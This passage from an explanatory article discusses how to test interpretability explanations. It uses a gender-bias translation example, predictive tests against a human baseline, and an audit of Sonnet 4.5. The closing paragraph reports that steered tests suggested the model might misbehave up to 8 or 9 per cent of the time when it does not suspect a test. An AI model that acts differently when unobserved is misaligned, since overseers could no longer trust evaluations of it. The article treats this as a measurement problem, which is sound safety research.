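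| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The grades are the researchers' own judgements and cover whole families of methods, so a particular study may do better or worse. None of the families met all three standards.

Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose a neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men, in which case it isn't. Both explanations fit every training example and predict the effect of switching the neuron off equally well, but they make different predictions for a female doctor or a man with another job.

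Lee and colleagues regard predicting an unknown problem as the strongest form of evaluation. For example, if researchers found that a model's internal representations of professions and genders were entangled, they could predict biased translations before anyone had seen one, then write sentences to test the prediction.

Earlier research on deciding whether one sentence follows from another shows why such a prediction needs checking. Researchers found that a model could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences. A later study found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on this shortcut, though it was natural to conclude that they did.

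A severe test would also need a baseline. Suppose that researchers use their explanation to write 100 sentences that they expect the translation model to get wrong, and register them before running the model. If the model fails on 40, the explanation may not deserve the credit, because a person who knows nothing about the network might have thought of equally difficult sentences. The researchers should therefore ask somebody without access to the model's internals, or another language model, to write 100 sentences with the same aim. The explanation has contributed something if the model fails on only 10 of these, but almost nothing if it fails on 38.

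Developers could apply the same standard to the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Anthropic's tests without steering suggested that the model would almost never misbehave when tempted, while the steered tests suggested a rate of up to 8 or 9 per cent in some situations. These are rival predictions about what the model does when it does not suspect a test. A company could record both before releasing a model, then measure how often the model misbehaves in comparable situations in real use.
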